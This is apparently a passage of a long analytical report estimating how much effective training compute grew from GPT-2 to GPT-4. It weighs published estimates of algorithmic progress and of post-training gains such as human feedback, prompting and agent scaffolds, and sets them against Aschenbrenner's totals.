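Whitfill did find one piece of evidence that Ho and colleagues had overstated progress. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the scale, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Doubling the data removes 23% of the error that comes from limited data if β is 0.37, but less than 3% if it is 0.04. Ho and colleagues' rate of progress has β in the denominator, so Whitfill's first-pass correction divides the rate by about nine. That would lower it from 0.43 OOMs a year to 0.05, and compute needs would halve only about every six years.

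That correction is probably too large. Whitfill himself wrote that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is that the experimental exponent describes how fast the loss above the floor shrinks, while Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no floor. If the floor made up nine-tenths of the loss, an exponent of 0.37 for the rest would appear as about 0.04 for the whole loss. The yearly improvement would appear smaller by the same proportion, so the estimated rate of progress, which is the yearly improvement divided by the exponent, would be about right.

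Ho and colleagues had considered the missing floor and given it little weight, since adding one left their exponents almost unchanged. However, this was not a strong test, because the floor they fitted was close to zero and the data could not determine its value. They thought the low exponent was better explained by the range of compute in their dataset, where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

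Whitfill also ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set true progress at 45% a year and varied the correlation between a laboratory's skill and the size of its training data. The fit estimated progress at 16.5% a year with a correlation of +0.5, and at 93% with −0.5. He warned against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ. Even so, a moderate correlation is enough to change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

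Anson Ho replied in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. He conceded that the assumption of equal algorithms across laboratories was "clearly false" and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill had also found a bug in the code, but it had little effect on the results. With updated data, Ho put the 2024 estimate at 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64.

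Ho still thought that progress of several times a year was likely, partly because different approaches gave similar answers. For instance, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3 times a year in 2025. But Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate that relies on models people chose to build, so these estimates could agree and all be wrong in the same direction.

Ho's better evidence is that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as the company's earlier GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. From this gap and the relationship between compute and score in other GPT models, he estimated an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. His overall best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but that includes post-training and describes recent progress.

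### Estimates from late 2025 and 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) addresses part of Whitfill's objection by allowing for differences between developers. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer. The release-period term measures progress that the whole field shared. Between the first period and the last, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, that progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. This is a little over half an OOM a year, close to Ho and colleagues' figure.

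The developer term corrects for a company that is consistently better than others, but not for differences between one company's models. Mertens and colleagues found that these differences are large. Among the main developers, a model near the top of the range got 41 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom, even after they adjusted for developer and date. Their data begins after GPT-4 had finished training, so it provides little evidence about the pace of improvement before 2022.

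Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) avoids comparing unlike models by using a public competition. Contestants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on a fixed text, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The organisers keep a full record of each winning method. Gundlach estimated from these records that efficiency had grown by a factor of about 1.6 (0.2 OOMs) a year since GPT-2.

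Allowing for better data raised the estimate to about 2.2 times a year, or 0.34 OOMs. But this adjustment assumes that OpenAI made about 10 passes over GPT-2's training text. The actual number is unknown, which is also why GPT-2's compute is so uncertain. Contestants also tune their methods to one target at one small model size, and Gundlach thought some improvements would not carry over to larger models.

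The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on AI risk. The paper draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that, at the time of their release, had reached a given score with the least training compute, and finds a gain of 16 to 60 times a year, or 1.2 to 1.8 OOMs. The estimate includes post-training, and it measures how much less compute later developers need to match a score that earlier models have already reached. They can do this partly by training a small model on a larger one's output, and the small model's FLOP total then usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

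None of these has replaced the 2024 estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still used a growth rate of 0.99 a year for pretraining, which is the 8.4-month halving time expressed in natural logarithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for its range of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches the ends of Ho and colleagues' original interval.

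### Why the evidence is thinnest for GPT-4

Every method that works from published models requires their training compute, or the parameter and token counts needed to calculate it. OpenAI withheld all of these for GPT-4. Other leading laboratories also became more secretive, so the estimates could not include reliable data on the largest models of GPT-4's time.

About 80% of the models with known training compute in Ho and colleagues' dataset used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The top of that range is about a thirtieth of GPT-3's training compute and a two-thousandth of GPT-4's. Applying the trend to GPT-4 therefore assumes that algorithmic improvements help as much at its scale as they did in much smaller runs. The formula also describes models that use all their parameters for every token, and GPT-4 reportedly did not.

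The missing models are unlikely to be typical. If OpenAI had better methods than it published, a trend fitted to published models would understate how efficiently it trained GPT-4. MIRI's analysis also leaves out proprietary models, and a commenter defending it under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that this probably makes its estimate too low. Mertens and colleagues do include GPT-4.5, their top-scoring model, but OpenAI has not published its parameter count or training tokens, so its place on their compute scale is an estimate.

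The data is also too sparse to show whether the pace changed. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020 and found no strong evidence of a speed-up, but they said the test could have missed a modest one. They did not run this test for any year after GPT-3's release.

People inside the laboratories have information that outsiders lack. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year". That is 0.6 OOMs a year, somewhat faster than the 2024 preprint's central estimate, but it describes the pace two years after GPT-4's release.

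## How much of that gain belongs to the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4?

Better training methods probably made OpenAI 10 to 30 times more efficient between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The evidence is thin, and 2 OOMs is possible. We can estimate the gain by applying the long-run efficiency trend to the time between the two models, or by adding up the improvements researchers made after GPT-2.

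### Applying the trend

Ho and colleagues found a median halving time of 8.4 months. GPT-2 and GPT-4 came out 49 months apart, which is enough for 5.8 halvings, or 1.8 OOMs (1.0 to 3.3 across their 95% interval). But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so its pretraining can't have used any method invented after that. Counting only to that date leaves 42 months, or five halvings, which is a factor of 32, or 1.5 OOMs (0.9 to 2.8).

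This goes beyond what Ho and colleagues claimed for the trend, because they warned that their fit could not give reliable information about shorter periods or particular inventions. They also checked more directly how much less compute later models needed to match GPT-2's perplexity, and found that the requirement halved every 5.9 months. With Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model from the same year, as the target, it halved every 14.9 months, even though the two models' ranges of loss overlapped. Over 42 months, the first rate gives 2.1 OOMs and the second gives 0.85.

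The trend also includes the transformer, which GPT-2 already used. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and Ho and colleagues estimated that it was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). Their trend adds up to about 22,000-fold, or 4.3 OOMs, between 2014 and 2023. Without the transformer, 3.5 OOMs remain, or 0.39 a year, which comes to 1.4 OOMs over the 42 months.

### Aschenbrenner's 1 to 2 OOMs

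In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated the algorithmic gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4 at 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The upper end is four years at his trend of half an OOM a year. For the lower end, he reasoned that GPT-3 was a simple scale-up of GPT-2, so he counted progress only from GPT-3 to the end of GPT-4's pretraining in 2022. That is about two years, or 1 OOM, which he called a conservative lower bound.

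He supported this with an argument from prices. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 at launch. For GPT-4 it charged $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output, so the much better model cost about the same to use. His argument runs as follows:

1. DeepMind's rule says that a developer should increase parameters and training text by the same factor. Parameters should then grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute.
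2. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameters.
3. With unchanged methods, GPT-4 should therefore have cost far more to run than GPT-3. It didn't, so better algorithms must have supplied about half of the growth in effective compute.

Physical compute grew by 1.8 OOMs from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that was half of the growth and the other half was algorithmic, the algorithmic gain was also 1.8 OOMs within 27 months. Compute needs would then have halved every 4.4 months, slightly faster than the fast end of Ho and colleagues' interval.

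Aschenbrenner called the calculation very naive and listed some of its flaws. Some improvements make a model cheaper to run but not to train, and others make training cheaper without shrinking the model. Two other flaws are that OpenAI sets its prices for commercial reasons and that computing became cheaper between the two launches.

The first step also fails if the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right. A 68-fold increase in compute, split evenly between parameters and text, would have made the model about 8 times as large as GPT-3, but the leak implies only about 1.5 times as many active parameters. Such a model would cost about as much to run as GPT-3 whether or not its algorithms were better. Aschenbrenner's other price comparisons involve GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came out after GPT-4, so they are evidence about a later period.

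### Rebalancing size and text

The best-understood improvement of these years corrected a mistake about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into model size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text as C^0.27, where C is compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2022 DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow about equally, and it trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

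*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, puts numbers into DeepMind's scaling law for a model with N parameters and D training tokens, which makes the gain easy to calculate:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Reaching a loss of L takes at least about 5.4 × 10^19/(L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP. GPT-3's predicted loss is 0.31 above the floor of 1.69. A well-balanced model could reach that loss with about 10^23 FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. Rebalancing therefore cut the compute needed at GPT-3's scale by a factor of 3, which matches the figure in Situational Awareness.

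With an implied 210 billion tokens, GPT-2 used less than 10% more compute than a well-balanced model would have needed, by the same formula. The formula counts repeated text as if it were new, which makes GPT-2 look more efficient than it was. Even so, the imbalance that DeepMind corrected seems to have begun with GPT-3. On this measure, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was less efficient than a plain scale-up, and rebalancing recovered the lost efficiency.

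### Mixture of experts

Researchers disagree more about mixture of experts, the sparse design that GPT-4 uses, according to the leak. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all of each layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only one or a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters without using more FLOP per token.

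*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at 7 to 11 times. The 11 is the number of chip-hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B divided by the number DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. But as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge, the two models differ in much more than their use of experts, and the developers used different chips. The 7 comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about 7 times faster than an ordinary model with the same FLOP per token.

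Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 2 times or less, based on studies that compared the best ordinary model with the best mixture-of-experts model at each compute budget. I find their lower figure more convincing, because any new design can look good when compared with an old model whose settings were poorly chosen. More generally, they found that papers introducing an improvement report larger gains than later papers that compare several improvements side by side.

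### Smaller changes to the network

Researchers also replaced several parts of the transformer between 2019 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested these parts one at a time on a model with 3.6 million parameters, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

- **Normalisation** rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep training stable. Doing it before each layer's main calculation, instead of after, gave a gain of 1.87 times.
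- **Position encoding** gives the model information about the order of the tokens. The newer rotary method was 1.44 times as efficient as the 2017 method.
- **The activation function** is a non-linear step inside each layer. A newer one called SwiGLU gave 1.17 times.
- **The learning-rate schedule** sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. The choice of schedule made less than 5% difference.

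Multiplying the individual gains gives a predicted improvement of 3.55 times. Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro" transformer with all four older parts, and the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. Their explanation is that an old part performs worse in a modern network than it did alongside other parts from its own time, so testing parts one at a time exaggerates the value of each.

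Other tests give larger figures. Sanderson and colleagues trained small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Rotary encoding, layer normalisation and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, together gave a gain of 3.5 times in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger one. GPT-2 already used layer normalisation, so its share of the gain does not belong to this period. Rotary encoding alone gave gains of 1.87 and 1.35 times. The gain shrank as the model grew, and GPT-2 has about 14 times as many parameters as their larger model.

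FlashAttention barely reduced the number of FLOP needed, but it cut training time by 22% for the smaller model and 34% for the larger. An improvement like this raises utilisation, so the hardware-based estimate of GPT-4's physical compute already includes it. Adding it to algorithmic progress as well would count it twice.

Situational Awareness cites a comparison in which a modernised transformer was 6 times as efficient as a GPT-3-style one at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.33 times over a 2017 design, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these changes GPT-4 includes.

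### What the 22,000-fold gain consists of

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the full 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, in results first published in November 2025 and revised a year later. In their small experiments, at about 10^15 FLOP, all the tested improvements together made the modern transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older type of language model that the transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. With published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers included, the total was still only about 76 times.

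They then tested whether the gain grows with scale by training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size, on the same web text. For each family of models, they fitted a power law to the loss above a floor of 1.9. The exponent was −0.067 for LSTMs, −0.089 for the Retro transformer and −0.093 for the modern one. A more negative exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with every extra order of magnitude of compute.

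Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues used as the compute budget for 2023, gives:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (rebalancing) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. The revised total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements could fill the gap.

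The largest factor, 352, does not belong to the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Removing it leaves 3.7 × 2.6, a gain of about 10 times, or 1 OOM. Gundlach and colleagues did not do this calculation, and the result needs some adjustments.

It is unclear whether the factor of 2.6 includes mixture of experts. Modernising the transformer gives a factor of 1.33, and multiplying that by 2 for mixture of experts gives 2.66. But the fitted curves for the Retro and modern transformers differ by about a factor of 2 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the network changes alone might explain most of the 2.6. If mixture of experts is a separate gain, the total rises to about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

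The subtraction also leaves out better data, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated at a gain of about 3 times. Including it raises the estimate from 1 OOM to about 1.5. But their Retro transformer imitates the 2017 design, and GPT-2 already had normalisation before each layer, the most valuable of the four changes, so the gain from that change should be removed. If GPT-2's balance of model size and training text was nearly right, some of the 3.7 should be removed too.

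The study's main weakness is the small scale of its experiments. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, points out that they stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs. The 2023 figures therefore extrapolate the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% put the total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP. They also had little earlier work to guide their LSTM settings, and better settings could shrink the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

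Most of this uncertainty concerns the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so it matters less for the GPT-2 to GPT-4 years. A more serious problem for those years is that GPT-4 used about 1,600 times the compute budget in the calculation.

### Starting from GPT-2 itself

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, started from GPT-2's recipe. They took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The 2019 text was OpenWebText, an imitation of the Reddit-linked pages GPT-2 was trained on. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text.

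Over the six years, better designs gave a gain of 3.7 times and better data a gain of 12 times. Their product is 44 times, but the measured improvement from the 2019 design and data to those of 2025 was only about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but Gundlach and colleagues' tests also found a combined gain well below the product.

A gain of 1.57 times a year comes to 0.7 OOMs over the 42 months to August 2022. That figure excludes the gain from rebalancing model size and text, because Patel and Han gave every recipe its best balance of the two, and it appears to exclude mixture of experts. Adding 0.3 OOMs for mixture of experts raises the total to 1.0, and adding the threefold gain from rebalancing raises it to about 1.5. Patel and Han used models far smaller than GPT-2 and expected many gains to appear only at larger scales. They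 also thought careful filtering of text might matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text.

The program nanochat offers another check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that nanochat, about seven years after GPT-2, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight H100 chips. At 30–50% utilisation, that training takes 2.6 to 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, 44 to 74 times less than Epoch AI's current figure for GPT-2. If the gain was spread evenly over the seven years, it comes to 0.8 to 0.9 OOMs over 42 months, or slightly over 1 with the older figure for GPT-2. Some of nanochat's training text is much newer than GPT-4, so the true share for the earlier years could be smaller.

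| Method | Algorithmic gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in OOMs |
|---|---|
| 8.4-month trend, to GPT-4's release | 1.8 (1.0 to 3.3) |
| 8.4-month trend, to the end of pretraining | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.8) |
| Situational Awareness | 1 to 2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without the LSTM switch | 1.0, or 1.5 with better data |
| Patel and Han's yearly rate | 0.7, or 1.0 to 1.5 with the missing changes |
| nanochat, spread evenly over seven years | 0.8 to 1.1 |

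### The gain depends on the starting method

When the gain from a method changes with scale, the measured gain depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new inventions along the way. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens as compute grows. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so growth is zero.

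*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that much of Ho and colleagues' trend arises in this way. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up, the fit would still have shown algorithmic progress every year. The post estimates that improvements to the core method since 2018, apart from the transformer and rebalancing, total less than a 10-fold gain.

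The estimated gain for GPT-4 also depends on which older method is the baseline. If it is Kaplan's rule, a training run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would produce a model with about 11 trillion parameters, trained on about 320 billion tokens, hardly more text than OpenAI used for GPT-3. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a well-balanced model is about 60 times as efficient as that one, a gain of 1.8 OOMs from rebalancing alone. If the baseline is instead GPT-3's actual ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, rebalancing improves efficiency by a little under 4 times, or 0.6 OOMs.

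This weakens the idea of effective compute, which multiplies physical compute by a single figure for algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls that formula misspecified, because algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. It also considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough compute to exploit them. If that is even partly true, GPT-4's algorithms would have helped less at GPT-2's compute, and adding the OOMs from algorithms to those from physical compute counts some of the benefit of scale as algorithmic progress.

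## Can post-training gains be counted in the same units, and what is the total?

GPT-4's base model had roughly 50,000 to 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2, or 4.7 to 5.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more, counting both physical compute and better pretraining methods. Researchers have also tried to convert post-training gains into FLOP. These gains equal about one more OOM on many tests, but they range from zero to more than three OOMs depending on the test, so there is no single number to add to the total.

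### What GPT-4 had that a bigger GPT-2 would have lacked

A GPT-2 trained with thousands of times more compute would still only continue text. OpenAI used human feedback to make GPT-4 answer questions and follow instructions. GPT-4 could also take in 8,192 tokens at once, eight times as many as GPT-2. Users had learned to use chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Developers also began to connect models to tools, such as calculators and web browsers, and to run them inside agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action, carries it out and returns the result, so that the model can attempt tasks with many steps.

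Some of these gains came after March 2023, when the jump to GPT-4 ended. Human feedback and the longer context came with the first GPT-4, and anyone could prompt it to reason in steps. But AutoGPT, the best-known early scaffold for GPT-4, became popular only in April. OpenAI also kept improving GPT-4's post-training. According to Situational Awareness, GPT-4's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from about 50% to 72% by mid-2024, and OpenAI's John Schulman attributed improvements like this to post-training. A total that includes these later gains covers more than the jump from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4.

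### The small model that people preferred

OpenAI measured the effect of human feedback a year before it released GPT-4. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and trained each in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
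2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion, on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, so the larger model had used about 130 times as much compute. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was also given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers had competed to write that prompt, spending an hour each.

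The result did not depend heavily on the particular raters. The roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, and a second group, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. Most of the test prompts came from customers already using an early InstructGPT, which gave the new model an advantage, but raters also preferred it on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

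The gain depended much more on the kind of task. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. Human feedback at first made the model worse on standard tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. Even then, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. The same training was therefore worth more than 130 times the compute on one measure but lowered the score on another.

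### Turning a better score into FLOP

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the compute-equivalent gain to post-training in general. They worked entirely from published results, which often gave only a lower bound. If a small model with a technique beats a large model without it, the gain must be greater than the ratio of their training compute. In other cases they assumed that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. For example, one method of checking solutions to maths problems raised a score by 8 points. A model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher without it, so the method was worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

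| Technique | Largest gain | Gain elsewhere | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 times, on a set of language tests | about 2 times on two other tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 67 times, on a letter puzzle | about 9 times on maths word problems | up to 10 times |
| Training to use tools | over 20 times, on facts, maths and dates | none in translation | unchanged |
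| Looking up similar text | 43 times, on Wikipedia articles | almost none on LAMBADA | up to 1.1 times |
| Agent scaffolding | over 10 times, on short programming problems | too little data | about 80 times |
| Human feedback (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 times, on raters' preferences | none on many language tests | unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied gave gains of more than 5 times, and many gave more than 20. Aschenbrenner summarised the gains as 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks, which is 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. The techniques also added little to training compute, since the extra training that some of them need, called fine-tuning, typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

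The 3,900 is the least reliable number in the table. It is the product of a gain of over 30 from imitating the contractors' answers and a gain of over 130 from reinforcement learning. It assumes that raters' preferences would have kept rising with model size far beyond the tested range. A model 3,900 times as large as the smallest InstructGPT would have had about 5 trillion parameters, and the largest one in the comparison had 175 billion. Davidson and colleagues also called the measure overly optimistic, because the raters were judging exactly what the training had optimised.

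### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a more direct comparison because OpenAI gave it access to GPT-4's base model. METR (2024) assembled 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that required web searches. It tested each version of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which let the model run code and commands on a computer.

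The base model completed 5% of the tasks, give or take 2 points, and the June 2023 version completed 30%, give or take 6. METR then put considerable effort into better tools and prompts, and into a reward model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Aschenbrenner also gives about 20% for the version released in March 2023.

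METR found that OpenAI's post-training had improved performance by about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in its best scaffold. Davidson and colleagues guess that GPT-4 used about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, though they note that nobody outside OpenAI knows either number. On that guess, post-training was equivalent to about one order of magnitude of training compute by June 2023. If scores rise evenly with each tenfold increase in compute, the 15-point gain at release was equivalent to about 0.6 orders of magnitude.

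Several features of the test could have inflated these gaps. METR spent only a day or two finding prompts that worked for the base model. It also dropped some types of task on which an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had never succeeded, so the remaining tasks suit models of roughly that strength. On the other hand, METR designed its improvements for GPT-4 and reused them on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort on the weaker model, the gap between the two models would probably have been smaller, and post-training would have been worth more relative to that gap.

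### Why the conversion is unreliable

The compute-equivalent gain from a technique depends on how much extra compute raises the score without it. Davidson and colleagues estimated this gain for a scaffold that raised a question-answering score by 39 points. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which they treated as a tenfold increase in compute, had added 15 points, so the scaffold was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the larger model had been only 10 points better, the factor would have been about 8,000, and if it had been 20 points better, about 90. A very large gain may therefore mean that more compute barely helps on that test. The estimate for one combination of techniques on MATH was 1.2 million times, and Davidson and colleagues thought some estimates of this kind were implausibly high.

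For some tasks the ratio has no meaning, because a plain language model can't browse the web or run a program, and no amount of extra training compute would let it match an agent that can.

The gain also depends on the model's size. Solved examples helped large GPT-3 models much more than small ones, chain-of-thought prompting usually helps more as models grow, and small versions of the tool-using model struggled to learn its tools. GPT-2 would presumably have gained little from GPT-4's post-training. Part of the apparent gain from post-training therefore comes from scale, which the count of physical compute already includes.

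Multiplying the gains from solved examples (26 times), chain-of-thought prompting on maths (9 times) and a program that picks the best of 100 solutions (26 times) gives a total equivalent to about a 6,000-fold increase in compute. That is more than the whole increase in physical compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on the older estimate. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain on any one task is much lower than the product, but too few studies had tested techniques both separately and together to confirm this. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, which extends their method to predict how the gains build up over time, includes a warning that it contains a lot of guesswork.

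Some improvements fall into two categories. Aschenbrenner counts longer context as unhobbling, but a model that can use more of the preceding text also predicts the next token better. Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic progress by how well models predict text, so their trend may already include some of the benefit of longer context. But their measure does not capture whether a model follows instructions, so there is little risk of counting human feedback twice.

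Finally, several techniques move compute from training to use. Choosing among 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute per problem, and the scaffold in the table takes about 80 times as much per answer. A total in training FLOP includes the improvement from these techniques but not the extra compute they use.

### The sum

Aschenbrenner adds 3.5 to 4 OOMs of physical compute to 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency and gets 4.5 to 6 OOMs, or a factor of 30,000 to 1 million. He leaves out unhobbling because it is hard to put on the same scale, but he thinks its gains were "at least on a roughly similar magnitude" as the other two. The gains of 5 to 30 times in his evidence support a weaker claim, since they are comparable to those from algorithms but far below the growth in physical compute.

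Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the total near the middle of Aschenbrenner's range. According to the article, the chips that trained GPT-4 in three months could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 about 300,000 times over, which is 5.5 OOMs. Todd divides 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 by 4 × 10^21 for GPT-2 to get a ratio of 5,000, then multiplies it by about 61 for better algorithms. The factor of 61 is close to what the 8.4-month halving time gives for the 49 months between the two releases. Counting algorithmic progress only up to the end of GPT-4's pretraining would roughly halve Todd's total, to about 160,000.

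Ablation experiments, which change a model's components to see how much each contributes, give a lower total. The estimates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply an algorithmic gain of about 10 times, or one OOM, excluding the switch to the transformer. Adding that to 3.7 OOMs of physical compute gives 4.7 OOMs, or about 50,000 times. Leaving out the gain from rebalancing, which GPT-2 may not have needed, lowers the total to 4.1 OOMs, or about 14,000 times. Adding the threefold gain from better data would raise it to 4.6 OOMs.

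The table starts from 3.7 OOMs of physical compute and 1.5 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency. The efficiency figure follows the 8.4-month trend up to the end of GPT-4's pretraining. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Total in OOMs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | |
| GPT-2 used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^21 | 5.5 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic progress counts until GPT-4's release | 5.5 | +0.3 |
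| GPT-4 is at either end of Epoch AI's 90% interval | 4.8 to 5.5 | −0.4 to +0.3 |
| Algorithms gained only 1 OOM, as the ablations imply | 4.7 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic trend is at either end of its 95% interval | 4.6 to 6.5 | −0.6 to +1.3 |
| Post-training adds 5 to 30 times | 5.9 to 6.7 | +0.7 to +1.5 |
| Post-training adds InstructGPT's 3,900 times | 8.8 | +3.6 |

The total depends most on how post-training gains are counted, and second most on the speed of algorithmic progress. Outside estimates of how many FLOP OpenAI used for each model involve a lot of guesswork, but this uncertainty affects the total less than one might expect.

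These differences affect forecasts. Aschenbrenner's trends of half an OOM a year each for compute and algorithms add up to one OOM a year. At that pace, a forecaster who puts the first jump at 4.7 OOMs would expect a second jump of the same size about ten months sooner than one who puts the first at 5.5.

### Does the total measure anything?

GPT-4's final training run used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, if the leak is right. Effective compute is a hypothetical figure for how much OpenAI would have needed to train an equally good model with GPT-2's methods. A total of 5.2 OOMs above GPT-2 implies more than 6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 30 times GPT-4's actual run. No one has reported training such a model, and it isn't clear what it would be, since GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text would be far too little for a run of that size.

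Critics of Situational Awareness object that it is unclear what its orders of magnitude measure. They argue that FLOP can be counted, but that a sum of FLOP, efficiency gains and unhobbling is a unit with no meaning outside the essay. The objection is strongest against unhobbling. Effective compute has a definition, and Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of that figure, but he still relies on unhobbling to argue that the next jump will turn chatbots into something like remote workers.

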